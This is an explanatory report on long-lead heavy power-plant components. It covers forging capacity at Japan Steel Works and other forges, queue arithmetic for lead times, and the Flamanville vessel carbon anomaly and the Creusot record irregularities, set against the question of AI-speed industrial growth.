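# Long-lead heavy components and single-source suppliers in large industrial projects

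## What long-lead components are and why so few factories make them

A long-lead component is a part of an industrial project that takes so long to arrive that the buyer has to order it well before the site is ready for it, often years before. Three well-known examples come from the electricity industry: the reactor pressure vessel at the centre of a nuclear power station, the large power transformer that connects a station or a big customer to the high-voltage grid, and the heavy-duty gas turbine that drives a gas-fired station. Only a few specialised plants make each of them, and some parts have been made by only one plant in the world. When orders rise faster than these plants can deliver, the projects that need the parts are delayed. These components are therefore a good test of how fast an industrial build-up could go, including one that AI systems direct.

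### The three components

A reactor pressure vessel is a thick steel container that holds the nuclear fuel while the reactor runs, so a station cannot load its fuel without one. It is also one of several barriers that keep radioactive material out of the environment, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on Reactor Pressure Vessel Issues*. For a large reactor of 1,300 megawatts, the European Nuclear Society's *pressure vessel* entry gives a height of about 12 metres, an inner diameter of 5 metres, walls about 25 centimetres thick and an empty weight of roughly 530 tonnes. Makers weld the cylinder together from thick plates or from ring forgings (rings that a press has shaped from hot steel), and a removable lid closes the top, according to the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Integrity*. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel more brittle. The vessel sits low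 in the reinforced middle of the reactor building, and World Nuclear News' *New material promises 120-year reactor lives* lists it among the very few major components that cannot be replaced, so the steel has to be right the first time.

A large power transformer changes the voltage of electricity. In the United States, power stations generally produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts, and long-distance lines carry it at 115 to 765 kilovolts because less energy is lost at high voltage. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), which defines a large transformer as one rated to handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes of power. A steel tank holds copper windings around a core of grain-oriented electrical steel, a thin silicon steel whose crystals line up in one direction to reduce energy losses. The whole unit weighs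 about 100 to 400 tons. Without a transformer, a finished power station cannot send its output into the grid, and a factory or data centre supplied by high-voltage lines cannot draw power.

A gas turbine has three main sections, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work*. A compressor draws in air and pressurises it, a combustion system mixes the air with fuel and burns it, and the hot gas expands through rows of fixed and rotating blades. The rotating blades drive the compressor and spin a generator. The gas can reach about 1,260°C, but some of the critical metals withstand only about 815 to 930°C, so air bled from the compressor cools them. Heavy-duty turbines are large and serve big power stations, while aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, are compact and suit smaller outputs.

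### The critical path and the queue

Whether a slow component delays a project depends on the rest of the schedule. The GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, defines the critical path as the longest-duration path through a project's sequence of activities. That path determines the earliest possible finish date, so a delay to any task on it delays the whole project. Other tasks usually have some float, which is the time they can slip without moving the finish date. If a transformer takes four years to arrive and the site will need it in five, the buyer has a year of float. If the site will need it in two, the transformer is on the critical path and the project will finish late even if the builders do their work on time.

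Buyers who know about long lead times order early. In October 2026 the Polish company PEJ allowed the reactor designer Westinghouse to begin ordering long-lead items for Poland's first nuclear power station, where construction should begin in 2028 and the first reactor should enter commercial operation in 2036. One of the first orders went to the Japanese engineering firm IHI, as World Nuclear News' *IHI to supply components for first Polish AP1000* (2026) reports. It covers work on the steel containment vessel that encloses the reactor and on a very large structural module. At this stage the work consists of preparing technical documents and quality plans, choosing suppliers and buying the first materials. Production falls under a later order. Ordering this early helps to secure factory capacity before other buyers take it, and it works for a programme with ten years' notice. Long lead times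 do most of their harm when demand rises suddenly, because buyers then have no such notice.

A buyer's lead time, the time from placing an order to delivery, has two parts. The first is the queue, or the time until the plant begins work on that order. The second is the making time, which the plant needs to produce one unit once work has started. A simple formula puts them together:

wait = backlog ÷ annual output + making time

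The backlog is the number of orders that the maker has accepted and not yet delivered. Take an invented plant with 100 units on order, none of them started, which makes 20 a year and needs one year for each. A new buyer waits 100 ÷ 20 + 1, or six years. If the plant could double its output overnight, the wait would fall to 100 ÷ 40 + 1, or three and a half years. It does not fall by half, because the making time stays where it was. (Published backlogs usually include units already in the workshop, so for them the formula overstates the wait by up to one making time.)

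Doubling a heavy factory's capacity takes time. Suppose it takes three years. The plant starts 60 of the 100 units in those three years and the other 40 in the fourth, so the new buyer takes delivery after five years instead of six. Buyers who order later get most of the benefit. If the plant meanwhile receives 30 orders a year and builds 20 units, each year the backlog grows by ten units and the wait by half a year, even though the plant has not slowed down.

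The American figures for transformers roughly fit the formula. Making a large transformer takes more than six months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and the average lead time in 2010 ranged from five to 16 months depending on where the plant was. When demand was high, lead times could reach 18 to 24 months, and most of the extra time was presumably spent in the queue. In extreme cases they ran up to five years, because a maker could not get a key part or material or had to do a lot of new engineering. The formula doesn't account for these delays. A plant with an empty order book can still deliver late if one of its parts suppliers has a queue.

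A new entrant has no queue of orders, but it has to build, equip and qualify a factory before it can deliver anything. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, told the solar-industry magazine pv magazine for *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that factory equipment takes two to four years to procure, depending on how specialised it is, especially the high-end systems for large power transformers. Makers of long-lead components therefore face long lead times for their own equipment. Qualification, the tests and records by which customers or regulators accept a new plant, process or part for service, adds more time, though some of it can run alongside the building work.

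### Why there are so few suppliers

Few factories make these components partly because the equipment can't be bought in small units. The World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*, a survey by the nuclear industry's trade body, puts the press for the vessels of the largest modern reactors at about 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes of force, working on hot steel ingots (the cast blocks from which forgings are shaped) of 500 to 600 tonnes. Reactor designers like large forgings because every weld between smaller ones needs checking throughout the life of the station. One such press commonly makes about four vessels a year alongside other work, though it could make more. Someone who wants capacity for one extra vessel a year must still buy a whole press, which is of little use without a steelworks that can supply ingots of that size. According to the association, the lack of a link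 to such a steelworks is part of the reason American forging plants never significantly upgraded their 8,000-tonne presses of the 1970s.

According to the association, very heavy forging plants operate only in Japan, China, South Korea, France and Russia. In 2009 Japan Steel Works was the single-source supplier of four parts of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, including the pressure vessel lid, meaning that no other firm in the world could make them to the required standard. More suppliers have emerged since, but a country with large presses may still need to import forgings. Three Chinese companies have presses of 15,000 tonnes or more, yet World Nuclear News' *Further Chinese order for Doosan Enerbility forgings* (2026) describes a contract for the South Korean company to supply ultra-large steam generator forgings for two reactors in Shandong.

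Equipment on this scale needs steady work to pay for itself, but demand is low and irregular. American buyers ordered 51 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas turbines in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 gigawatts a year over the past 20 years, according to Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, an analysis for the market-data firm S&P Global Energy. A factory large enough to fill the 2025 orders would have left about four-fifths of its capacity idle in an average year. For transformers, variety is as much of a problem as volume. Utilities specify each transformer for its place in the grid, and the U.S. Department of Energy cites an industry estimate of about 1.3 units per design. Manufacturers can therefore hardly build transformers for stock or spread the cost of a design over a long production run.

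That variety also makes the work depend on skilled people. Every new design has to balance material costs, electrical losses, labour hours and the limits of what a railway or road can carry. Building the core takes a highly trained workforce, and final assembly needs very clean conditions because a tiny amount of dust or moisture can spoil the transformer's performance. Eva Gonzalez Isla, who covers grids for the research firm BloombergNEF, told pv magazine that the time needed to train engineers for bespoke designs limits how fast factories can expand. Reopening a closed plant does not bring back the trained workers it lost.

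Qualification favours firms already in the business. Before a utility accepts a bid for a large transformer, it audits the maker's production and quality control and inspects the factory, which can take up to several years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Nuclear suppliers also need accreditation, the best known being the N-stamp of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. This barrier is probably lower than it looks when a government wants many suppliers at once. China had six N-stamp holders at the end of 2009 and 26 by October 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association. But that list includes makers of valves and motors, for whom moving into nuclear work is much easier than it is for a forge starting on pressure vessels.

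The last reason is that manufacturers have lived through booms that ended and are wary of expanding. Turbine orders peaked in the early 2000s and have only now come near that level again. Japan Steel Works had nearly finished a large expansion when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, after which it expected orders to fill only 70% of its new capacity. Demand for grid equipment stayed roughly flat for a decade, and some factories closed. Gonzalez Isla says that manufacturers hesitate to invest because they see the present surge as "another quick wave". This caution is reasonable for each firm, even if it leaves customers as a group short of supply. Customers can remove some of this caution by sharing the risk. Hitachi Energy uses long-term framework agreements and capacity reservation contracts to decide when to expand. Turbine makers, whose order books now stretch several years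 ahead, sell similar agreements called slot reservations, which hold a place in future production before the customer signs a firm order.

### AI timescales

The industry expects to grow slowly. Luckow estimates that the turbine makers' current plans would raise annual production capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. Over four years, that is a little under 7% a year, and at that rate capacity would take about ten years to double.

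AI hardware output is growing much faster. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Their estimate appeared in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Some of the growth comes from better chips, so the comparison with heavy industry is a little unfair. The total computing power of the TPUs, a type of AI chip, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Turbines and transformers improve much more slowly, so their makers would have to meet most of any rise in demand by delivering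 more machines.

"AI timescales" here means that physical output or computing capacity doubles in about one or two years. Computing capacity already grows that fast. Physical output as a whole does not, but some growth models of advanced AI allow for it if AI systems take over much of industry's design, purchasing, planning and eventually labour. Would the time needed to make the vessel, the transformer and the turbine then limit the speed of such a build-up?

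Presses, qualified plants and experienced staff take years to add. On one view, they would therefore limit how fast output could grow, however quickly AI systems handled the rest of the work.

The other answer is that existing makers or new competitors could expand fast enough. On this view, past growth was slow because demand was weak and uncertain, and buyers with firm orders, a lot of money and AI labour would get new factories built quickly or find a way to do without the missing part.

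## Japan Steel Works and the forgings for reactor pressure vessels

In 2008 many people in the nuclear industry expected a single factory to limit how many large reactors the world could build. Japan Steel Works' Muroran plant, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, was the only one able to make the central part of the biggest pressure vessels in one piece. The company then tripled its capacity in about three years, but much of the expected demand failed to appear. Its experience is good evidence of how fast a heavy forge can grow when customers pay in advance, but weaker evidence of the effects of a lasting shortage, because the reactor boom ended before they could be observed.

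### From scrap steel to finished vessel

The Muroran plant makes its largest ingots from scrap. Workers melt it in an electric furnace at up to 2,000 degrees and fill five ladles with 120 tons of liquid steel each, according to a 2008 article in The Japan Times. They inject argon gas to carry off impurities and add manganese, chromium and nickel to harden the steel. The five ladles make one ingot, a rough cylinder 4.2 metres wide that weighs about 600 tons. Makers of such ingots pour the steel in a vacuum to draw out dissolved hydrogen, which could otherwise crack the forging from the inside after it cools.

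The ingot solidifies slowly from the outside in, and its ingredients don't stay evenly mixed. Carbon collects towards the top, which later became a serious problem at Creusot Forge in France. Steelmakers therefore try to predict the result before they pour. Japan Steel Works' *原子力技術講習* (2026) advertised a five-day student course at Muroran in September 2026, with exercises that included working out a suitable pouring speed, how long an ingot takes to solidify and how its composition will vary within it.

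The forge then crops the ingot, cutting off the top and bottom, where impurities and shrinkage cavities gather. Partly for this reason, a finished forging weighs much less than its ingot. According to the World Nuclear Association, Shanghai Electric, a Chinese heavy forging company, can cast a 600-tonne ingot, but its largest forging weighs 350 tonnes.

The press then squeezes the hot steel, which closes the remaining cavities and makes the grain more regular, so that the metal is equally strong throughout. To make a ring, workers flatten the block, open a hole through its middle, pass a heavy bar through the hole and press the wall against the bar while they turn the ring. The steel cools as they work, so they return it to the furnace between pressings. At Muroran this cycle took five pressings over three weeks, according to The Japan Times. Rings up to 6.2 metres across fit inside the press.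 For larger ones, up to 10 metres, the plant developed a device with a rotating roller that works outside the press frame. These dimensions come from *室蘭製作所における原子力発電機器用鍛鋼品の取組み* (佐藤, 2009), a presentation by the company's managing director, Ikuo Sato, to a panel of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. To make domed heads, the press forces the steel into a shaped die. The forge tries out new shapes on small models made of lead.

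Heat treatment gives the ring its final strength. Workers heat it, cool it quickly and then reheat it to a lower temperature so that the steel becomes tough as well as hard. The middle of a thick wall cools more slowly than its surface, so engineers calculate the cooling rate in advance. Machinists then cut the ring to its exact dimensions. Muroran's largest machine tools can hold a workpiece of 400 tonnes, according to Japan Steel Works' *JSW Integrated Report 2025* (2025), but workers still do some filing and scraping by hand. Inspectors measure the ring and send ultrasound through the wall to find hidden flaws.

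A different company often turns the forgings into a vessel. Its workers coat the inside of each piece with stainless steel to prevent rust, weld the pieces together, heat the welds to relieve stress and inspect everything again. This takes far longer than the pressing. The Spanish manufacturer ENSA received the first of six forgings for one vessel in February 2009 and expected to finish the vessel by mid-2012, according to the World Nuclear Association. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which also buys its forgings, needed about three years per vessel and hoped to cut this to two. The Russian factory Atommash won a contract for two reactors in Belarus in April 2013 and shipped the first vessel in October 2015.

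A vessel spends only three weeks of its two to three years of manufacture at the press. More presses would let the industry produce more vessels a year, but the first additional vessel would still arrive years after the order. To shorten that time, manufacturers would have to speed up welding, machining and inspection.

### Why one-piece parts narrow the choice

Designers like large forgings partly because they leave fewer welds to inspect over the life of the station. Sato adds that reactors were becoming more powerful and that customers wanted shorter construction times. The Muroran plant responded by making parts bigger and combining several into one. According to Sato's parts lists, the vessel of the EPR, a large French reactor, has seven main forgings, including a closure head, a separate flange for the head, and two shells around the core. The vessel of Westinghouse's AP1000 has five,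 because the head and its flange are a single piece and there is one core shell instead of two.

Larger parts need larger ingots. The EPR's nozzle shell, the thick ring to which the coolant pipes connect, requires a 500-tonne ingot. At first, only Japan Steel Works could forge this shell or the AP1000's closure head. Each EPR or AP1000 also needs about 4,000 tonnes of forgings, roughly double the amount in an older reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association. Designers used larger parts to remove welds, but this reduced the number of forges that could supply the reactors and took up more of the remaining forges' time.

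They could have reversed this choice. John Fees, chief executive of the American manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, told The Japan Times that welding two smaller forgings together "shouldn't be off the table". American and French makers had used the method for 40 years, and Chinese makers were still using it. The French reactor builder Areva was considering a change to its newest design that would let it make the central part from a 350-ton ingot, which it could have produced itself after spending about $155 million. Either change would have required inspecting extra welds or more engineering time. But Japan Steel Works had a monopoly only on the designs that customers preferred, so a buyer facing a queue of many years could have accepted a less convenient one. Faster welding methods, such as electron-beam welding, would make that choice easier.

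### The expansion of 2008 to 2011

Japan Steel Works' Muroran plant could make about four vessels a year with their main associated components, and the company claimed 80% of the world market for large nuclear forgings. Around 130 of its vessels were in service. The World Nuclear Association thought as many as 237 reactors might be built by 2030, or more than ten a year, compared with fewer than four construction starts a year since the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Ron Pitts of the engineering company Fluor expected "real delays in deliveries" if 50 to 100 reactors went ahead, and put the cost of the heavy forgings at $300 million to $350 million per reactor.

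The Japan Times reported that utilities made down payments of $100 million on parts they would not need for years. UniStar, an American venture, reserved forging slots in 2006 for a reactor it did not expect to finish until 2015.

The queue formula shows why. With ten orders a year and an output of four sets a year, the backlog would have grown by six sets a year, and each year's delay in ordering would have added a year and a half to the wait. At an output of eight, the company's first expansion plan, the backlog would still have grown by two sets a year, while at twelve it would have shrunk.

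Japan Steel Works was less confident than its customers. Its orders had collapsed after a new German government promised in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and it had lost money for three consecutive years. Sato, who managed the Muroran plant in 2008, doubted that American companies would build all the reactors they were discussing. "Our concern is the U.S.," he said. Even so, the company had already decided to invest 40 billion yen across the group in its 2007 and 2008 financial years, up from 10 billion yen in 2006, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders*.

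Areva helped Japan Steel Works decide to expand by agreeing to buy large forgings until at least 2016 and taking a 1.3% stake in the company. Japan Steel Works then raised its target from doubling capacity to tripling it, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works to triple capacity*. The first phase was to cost 50 billion yen ($523 million) and run to mid-2011, and a second, costing 30 billion yen ($314 million), was to follow a year later. Five of the utilities' down payments would have roughly covered the first phase, so customers bore much of the risk.

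A second press of 14,000 tonnes would have been of little use alone, so the first phase also included a new forging shop with heavy cranes and heat treatment equipment. Under Sato's plan, nuclear capacity would rise from 4 sets a year to 5.5, then 8.5 and finally 12. To supply the presses, the steelworks had to increase its production from 9,000 to 15,600 tonnes a month and its output of the largest ingots, weighing 350 to 600 tonnes, from 24 to 86 a year. Sato listed the risk of such large investments among the company's problems, along with a shortage of mid-career workers.

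Japan Steel Works finished the first phase of its expansion in March 2010, more than a year ahead of the announced date, and reached a capacity of twelve sets a year in 2011. The extra output took longer, and World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain* gave mid-2012 as the time when customers should notice the difference. Capacity had grown from four sets a year to twelve in roughly three years, a doubling time of about two years. That is at the slow end of the AI timescales defined earlier, and one experienced company achieved it with an existing site, steelworks and trained staff. The expansion cost about 10 billion yen for each additional set a year.

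### What happened to the orders

After the Fukushima accident, Japan Steel Works expected to fill only 70% of its new capacity. According to World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book*, it hoped for about 50 billion yen of overseas orders in the rest of the financial year to March 2012, mostly from France and China, and after that for six or seven large products a year, worth 45 to 50 billion yen in total. (The article first said that the company had received these orders, and was corrected to say that it expected them.) The later forecast works out at about 7 billion yen per product, so the company probably meant sets of parts rather than single forgings. If so, it was hoping to use a little over half of its capacity of twelve.

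Even this was too optimistic in the long run. In the year to March 2023, the company's entire materials and engineering business had sales of only 33.9 billion yen, according to Japan Steel Works' 2025 report. That business includes turbine shafts, steel plate and maintenance services as well as nuclear parts, so nuclear sales alone must have been far below 45 billion yen. Other Japanese manufacturers saw similar declines. IHI's nuclear business halved after 2011, and the company has supplied no pressure vessels since about then, according to the World Nuclear Association.

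At 7 billion yen per set, eight additional sets a year would have brought in 56 billion yen, so the 80-billion-yen expansion would have cost less than a year and a half of extra sales. The investment looked very good if the orders came, but the company did not get enough of them to keep its second giant press busy, and it took a financial loss.

One part of the 2008 forecast was clearly wrong. Critics thought that capacity would fall short even after Muroran doubled its output. They didn't allow for a tripling, which would have been enough for this plant alone to supply the predicted ten or so reactors a year.

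Masahisa Nagata, the company's chief executive, said that any competitor would need more than five years to catch up with its technology. Some competitors had large presses sooner than that. Shanghai Electric added a 16,500-tonne press in 2008, China Erzhong added one of about 16,000 tonnes in 2009, and South Korea's Doosan started up a 17,000-tonne press in 2010. But having a press doesn't guarantee the ability to forge the hardest parts. Westinghouse still depended on Muroran for those in 2009, and Nagata's estimate may have been about right for them. In Britain, Sheffield Forgemasters had arranged 170 million pounds of financing for a 15,000-tonne press, which was due to start up in 2013. A new government cancelled the loan in June 2010, and in 2016 the company still could not make the very largest EPR forgings.

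Nobody can test what would have happened if the boom had continued. A utility that ordered in 2008 without a reserved slot would have had its vessel in 2014 or 2015, because the extra forgings would have started to appear around mid-2012 and turning them into a vessel would have taken another two or three years. The people who warned of delays were probably right about the first six or seven years, but probably wrong about later years, when Muroran and the new Asian presses would have had more than enough capacity.

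### Muroran in 2025 and 2026

Orders have now recovered, partly because of gas turbines. The same plant forges the large shafts for gas-fired power stations, and demand for them has risen sharply because data centres need electricity. At the end of March 2025 the group had a record backlog of 396.9 billion yen, though this includes defence equipment and plastics machinery. In November 2025 its president, Toshio Matsuo, said it had received orders for small modular reactors in the previous financial year. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reported that he expected the AP1000 to become a major opportunity once customers confirmed construction and chose their manufacturers.

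In July 2026 Japan Steel Works decided to double its capacity for nuclear products by the year to March 2029, compared with the year to March 2026. It set out the decision in *中期経営計画「JGP2028」アップデートに関するお知らせ* (2026), a revision of its medium-term plan. This time, rather than relying on another giant press, the company plans to hire more people and raise productivity to make full use of its existing equipment. It will also add machine tools and automate more of the machining and inspection.

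This suggests that the 2010 expansion left Muroran with spare pressing capacity and that the shortage is now in other parts of production. The weaknesses the company lists in its 2025 report support this. They include limited facilities for large-scale machining, too little automation and difficulty keeping the factory evenly busy when every product is made to order. The company also has trouble recruiting because the local population is shrinking. The target is expressed as an index rising from 1.0 to 2.0, not as a number of vessels, so it is unclear whether Muroran would then make more or fewer than the twelve sets a year it could make in 2011.

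New equipment will mostly help with the shafts. A manipulator, the machine that holds and turns a hot ingot under the press, started work in April 2026. The company is also installing a very large lathe and new remelting equipment, which purifies steel by melting it a second time. Both should be finished by March 2028. The company plans to increase its capacity for power station shafts by half between the years ending March 2026 and March 2029. In a rapid build-up, gas turbine makers and reactor builders would compete for the same steelworks, presses and lathes.

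Japan Steel Works has also raised its sales target for the materials and engineering business from 52.5 billion to 80 billion yen for the year to March 2029. So far it is on schedule. In the six months to September 2026 the business had sales of about 24.2 billion yen, 17.9% more than a year earlier, and the plant was working on nuclear orders from France, according to JAIF. New nuclear orders fell in the same period, which the company attributed to the timing of projects.

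Small reactors could bring Japan Steel Works more work. In March 2026 the American and Japanese governments announced that GE Vernova and Hitachi would build BWRX-300 reactors in Tennessee and Alabama for up to $40 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump, Takaichi Unveil $40 Billion US Nuclear Project (Correct)* (2026). The next month Japan Steel Works signed a memorandum of understanding about the BWRX-300 with the two companies' joint nuclear business, though this is not an order. Its Muroran plant will also have competition. In October NuScale, another American developer, gave Doosan a contract for the upper part of the reactor vessel in its power module, as World Nuclear News' *Doosan to manufacture upper reactor vessel for NuScale SMR* (2026) reported.

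Small reactors may not ease a shortage. Their vessels can be smaller, which should allow more forges to compete. But a 300-megawatt reactor has about a quarter of the output of a large one, so producing the same amount of electricity takes about four vessels, each with its own machining and inspection. Japan Steel Works considers its capacity for small and medium-sized products and short production runs a weakness, because it organised its Muroran plant around very large pieces.

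### Who else can make them

Seven companies in five countries have most of the world's capacity to forge parts for large vessels. The figures below come from the World Nuclear Association, except for the Muroran ingot size, which comes from Japan Steel Works. A "set" is a pressure vessel with its main associated components.

| Country | Company | Largest press (tonnes) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Sets a year |
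| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Japan Steel Works | 14,000 (two) | 670 | 12 |
| South Korea | Doosan | 17,000 | 540 | about 5 |
| China | China First Heavy Industries | 15,000 | 715 | 5 |
| China | Shanghai Electric | 16,500 | 600 | 6 |
| China | China Erzhong | 16,000 | 650 | 5 |
| Russia | OMZ Izhora | 15,000 | 600 | 4 or more |
| France | Framatome (Creusot Forge) | 11,300 | 500 | no figure |

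Many of these figures are between five and 17 years old, and most are companies' stated capacities rather than actual deliveries. The figures for the three Chinese forges total 16 sets a year, while the association puts the whole country's capacity at about ten, with a plan to reach 20. In Russia, Atommash can also complete five vessels a year but has relied on other plants for its forgings. In India, Larsen & Toubro has a plant for 600-tonne ingots but no published rate for complete sets.

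Actual output has been much lower. Atommash's parent company made three vessels in 2020. Doosan's factory opened in 1976 and had supplied 32 vessels by mid-2017, an average of fewer than one a year. World Nuclear News reported in August 2026 that Doosan will deliver eight steam generator parts of up to 130 tonnes each by 2029 under its Shandong contract.

If China makes ten sets a year, the world total in the table is about 31, three times the rate of construction that alarmed the industry in 2008. At roughly 1.2 gigawatts per reactor, that is about 37 gigawatts a year, less than the 51 gigawatts of gas turbines that American buyers ordered in 2025. The forges could support a nuclear programme that is large by the standards of the past 30 years. But a build-up that doubled every year or two would use up their spare capacity within a few years, and utilities would then need forges in several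 countries to expand at the same time, as the Muroran works did.

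## Creusot Forge and the time it takes to prove a forging sound

Forging capacity is useful only if regulators and customers accept the parts. For Flamanville 3, an EPR reactor in Normandy, acceptance took far longer than the forging. Creusot Forge, a plant in Burgundy that then belonged to Areva, made the domes for the top and bottom of the reactor's pressure vessel in 2006 and 2007. Tests on a similar dome at the end of 2014 revealed too much carbon in the steel. The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, did not authorise the vessel until October 2018, and it limited how long the owner, EDF, could use the top.

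### Why carbon gathers in a large ingot

Steel can hold less carbon as a solid than as a liquid, so the crystals that form in a cooling ingot push some of their carbon into the liquid around them. The base of the ingot freezes first and ends up with less carbon than average, while the top freezes last and ends up with more. Metallurgists call this segregation, and it tends to be worse in bigger ingots because they take longer to freeze. A forge removes the worst of it by cropping the ingot, but has to judge how much to cut off.

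The vessel steel normally contains 0.16% carbon, and the French design code allows up to 0.22% in a finished part, according to *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017), a report by the regulator, ASN, and its technical adviser, IRSN. Areva aimed for 0.18% when it poured the ingots, so that the carbon-poor base would still be strong enough. Each ingot weighed about 157 tonnes. Creusot cut off 20% at the top and 8 or 9% at the bottom, but some carbon-rich steel remained in the middle of each dome, towards the outer surface. Areva later measured up to 0.314% carbon there in the Flamanville head (the removable top) and up to 0.298% in the bottom.

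IRSN (2017) explained that the EPR's large heads needed heavier ingots than those for earlier vessels, and that the forge had not taken every precaution to remove the carbon-rich steel. The move to larger parts therefore brought a new technical risk as well as a shortage of suppliers. But a 157-tonne ingot is less than a third of the weight of the largest that the World Nuclear Association lists for Creusot, so the problem arose well within the plant's stated capacity.

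Extra carbon makes steel stronger under a steady pull but less tough, so cracks spread through it more easily. It also raises the temperature below which steel becomes brittle. The danger is greatest when the water in the vessel changes temperature suddenly, for example after a pipe break, because the shock can pull an existing crack open. If the vessel broke, nothing would cool the fuel, so the safety case has to show that a break is impossible, as ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) explains.

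A simple way to check toughness is to strike a small bar of the steel and measure how much energy it absorbs as it breaks. The French rules mention 60 joules at 0°C. Six bars from the centre of a similar head averaged 52 joules, and the worst absorbed only 36. Bars from the part of the Flamanville head where the maker normally takes its samples had averaged 184 joules. The routine acceptance tests did not reveal the problem because the samples did not come from the centre. Ultrasound did not reveal it either, because it detects cracks and cavities but does not measure carbon.

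### Seven years without the right tests

French rules introduced in 2005 required manufacturers to qualify their processes by testing ordinary areas of a part as well as the most heavily stressed ones. ASN reminded Areva of this in July 2007, according to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor*. Areva sent a file in 2008 and another in 2010, but the few test results in them could not demonstrate the quality of those areas. ASN repeated its demand in March 2011. Areva proposed a test programme in 2012, and the first results arrived at the end of 2014, after EDF had installed the vessel.

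Critics think EDF and Areva had earlier warnings. Laponche and Labrousse (2026), in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, write that ASN told EDF about serious quality problems at Creusot in 2005 and that Areva identified the composition anomaly in 2006. ASN's own account doesn't go that far, but ASN (2017) found that Areva had assessed the risk of segregation inadequately, even though the phenomenon was known and techniques existed to eliminate it.

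Meanwhile Creusot kept making domes in much the same way. By 2013 it had produced a head for the Hinkley Point project in England and a head and a bottom for an American project. All three had surface carbon levels of 0.29% to 0.32%. An early test could have limited the fault to one or two parts instead of five.

### Testing the sacrificial domes

ASN announced the problem on 7 April 2015. Areva could not cut samples from the Flamanville vessel without ruining it, so it proposed to destroy two of the other domes. In early 2016, measurements showed that the carbon-rich zone in one dome extended past the middle of the wall. Areva had assumed the steel there was sound, so it had to change its argument, test a third dome and take deeper samples.

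Workers cut each dome in half, then into blocks 40 centimetres wide, then into slices. They mapped the carbon in each slice to decide where to take the samples, and laboratories in Germany, Belgium and Britain did most of the mechanical tests. To apply the results to Flamanville, Areva also had to show that all five domes were alike. It compared their carbon content, the amount of metal removed at each stage and the time workers took to move each hot dome from the furnace to the quenching tank (five to seven minutes).

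Engineers then assumed that the steel contained the smallest crack their inspections could detect and calculated a reserve factor for it:

reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress on the crack)

A reserve factor above 1 means the crack should not start to grow, even with the safety margin included. The extra carbon reduced the reserve factors considerably, but all of them stayed above 1. IRSN's own calculations gave no reason to doubt Areva's results.

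The programme needed close supervision, so ASN appointed the inspection company Bureau Veritas to monitor it. The company's estimates of the time this took add up to about 2,280 person-days, or roughly ten person-years. Only a third of that time went on field inspections, and the rest went on preparation, reporting and management.

### The Creusot records and the operating reactors

The discovery also led ASN to question how Creusot had been run. Areva's first review went back only to 2010, and ASN considered it "relatively superficial", according to the trade publication NS Energy. ASN told Areva to extend the review back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first EPR parts.

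In April 2016 Areva reported irregular records for about 400 parts made since 1965, of which about 50 seemed to be in service in French power stations, according to the Indian newspaper DNA. The records contained inconsistencies, changes or omissions in manufacturing details and test results. The following month Areva said that some documents might have been falsified and began to review 6,000 files, the journalist Geert De Clercq reported. An outside auditor, Apave, could not reach an overall conclusion about the work Creusot Forge did before 2010.

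Many of the irregularities turned out to be harmless, but establishing this meant examining each case. Of the 23 cases that seemed most significant for safety, 21 did not call the parts into question, according to Dalton's *Majority Of Most Significant Le Creusot Cases Do Not Pose Safety Challenges* (2016). ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) describes how the first investigations found 89 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors, and how in September 2017 ASN made the restart of reactors depend on specific results from a wider review. ASN also set conditions for Creusot to resume manufacturing. In January 2018 the regulator's president expected the file review to finish by the end of that year, according to Dalton's *Le Creusot Forge Problems ‘Are Now Behind Us’, Says French Regulator* (2018).

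EDF searched its other reactors for the same excess carbon. It told ASN that 18 of its 58 reactors had steam generators whose bottom heads might be affected, according to Nuclear Engineering International. (A steam generator uses hot water from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water.) Some of these heads came from another forge, Japan Casting & Forging Corporation, so bad management at Creusot was not the only cause of the carbon problem, though the irregular records were Creusot's.

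### Accepting the vessel and replacing its head

In October 2017 ASN concluded that the vessel was fit for use, provided that EDF regularly inspected the bottom for new cracks. Nobody could confirm that similar inspections of the head were feasible, because the fittings that pass through it get in the way, so ASN barred use of the head after 31 December 2024.

Areva and EDF had argued against replacing the parts before start-up. They estimated that it would take at least 75 months to obtain and fit a new head, and 86 months to repair the bottom, which would have meant lifting out the vessel and rebuilding some of the concrete around it. Both companies had an interest in high estimates, and ASN and IRSN did not examine the estimates in their report. But the new head took longer than the companies had estimated. Its manufacture had begun by October 2017, and EDF announced its arrival at Flamanville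 in June 2026, at least 104 months later.

That figure is a poor guide to how fast a forge and workshop could make a head in an emergency, because the need became less urgent. When ASN authorised the vessel in 2018, EDF planned to start the reactor in autumn 2019. Other construction delays pushed this back, and ASN (2023) extended the old head's use until the first refuelling outage. The reactor started in September 2024 and reached full power in December 2025, according to EDF's *La centrale nucléaire de Flamanville* (2026). The steel problem probably didn't determine the finishing date, since ASN had cleared the vessel almost six years before the reactor started.

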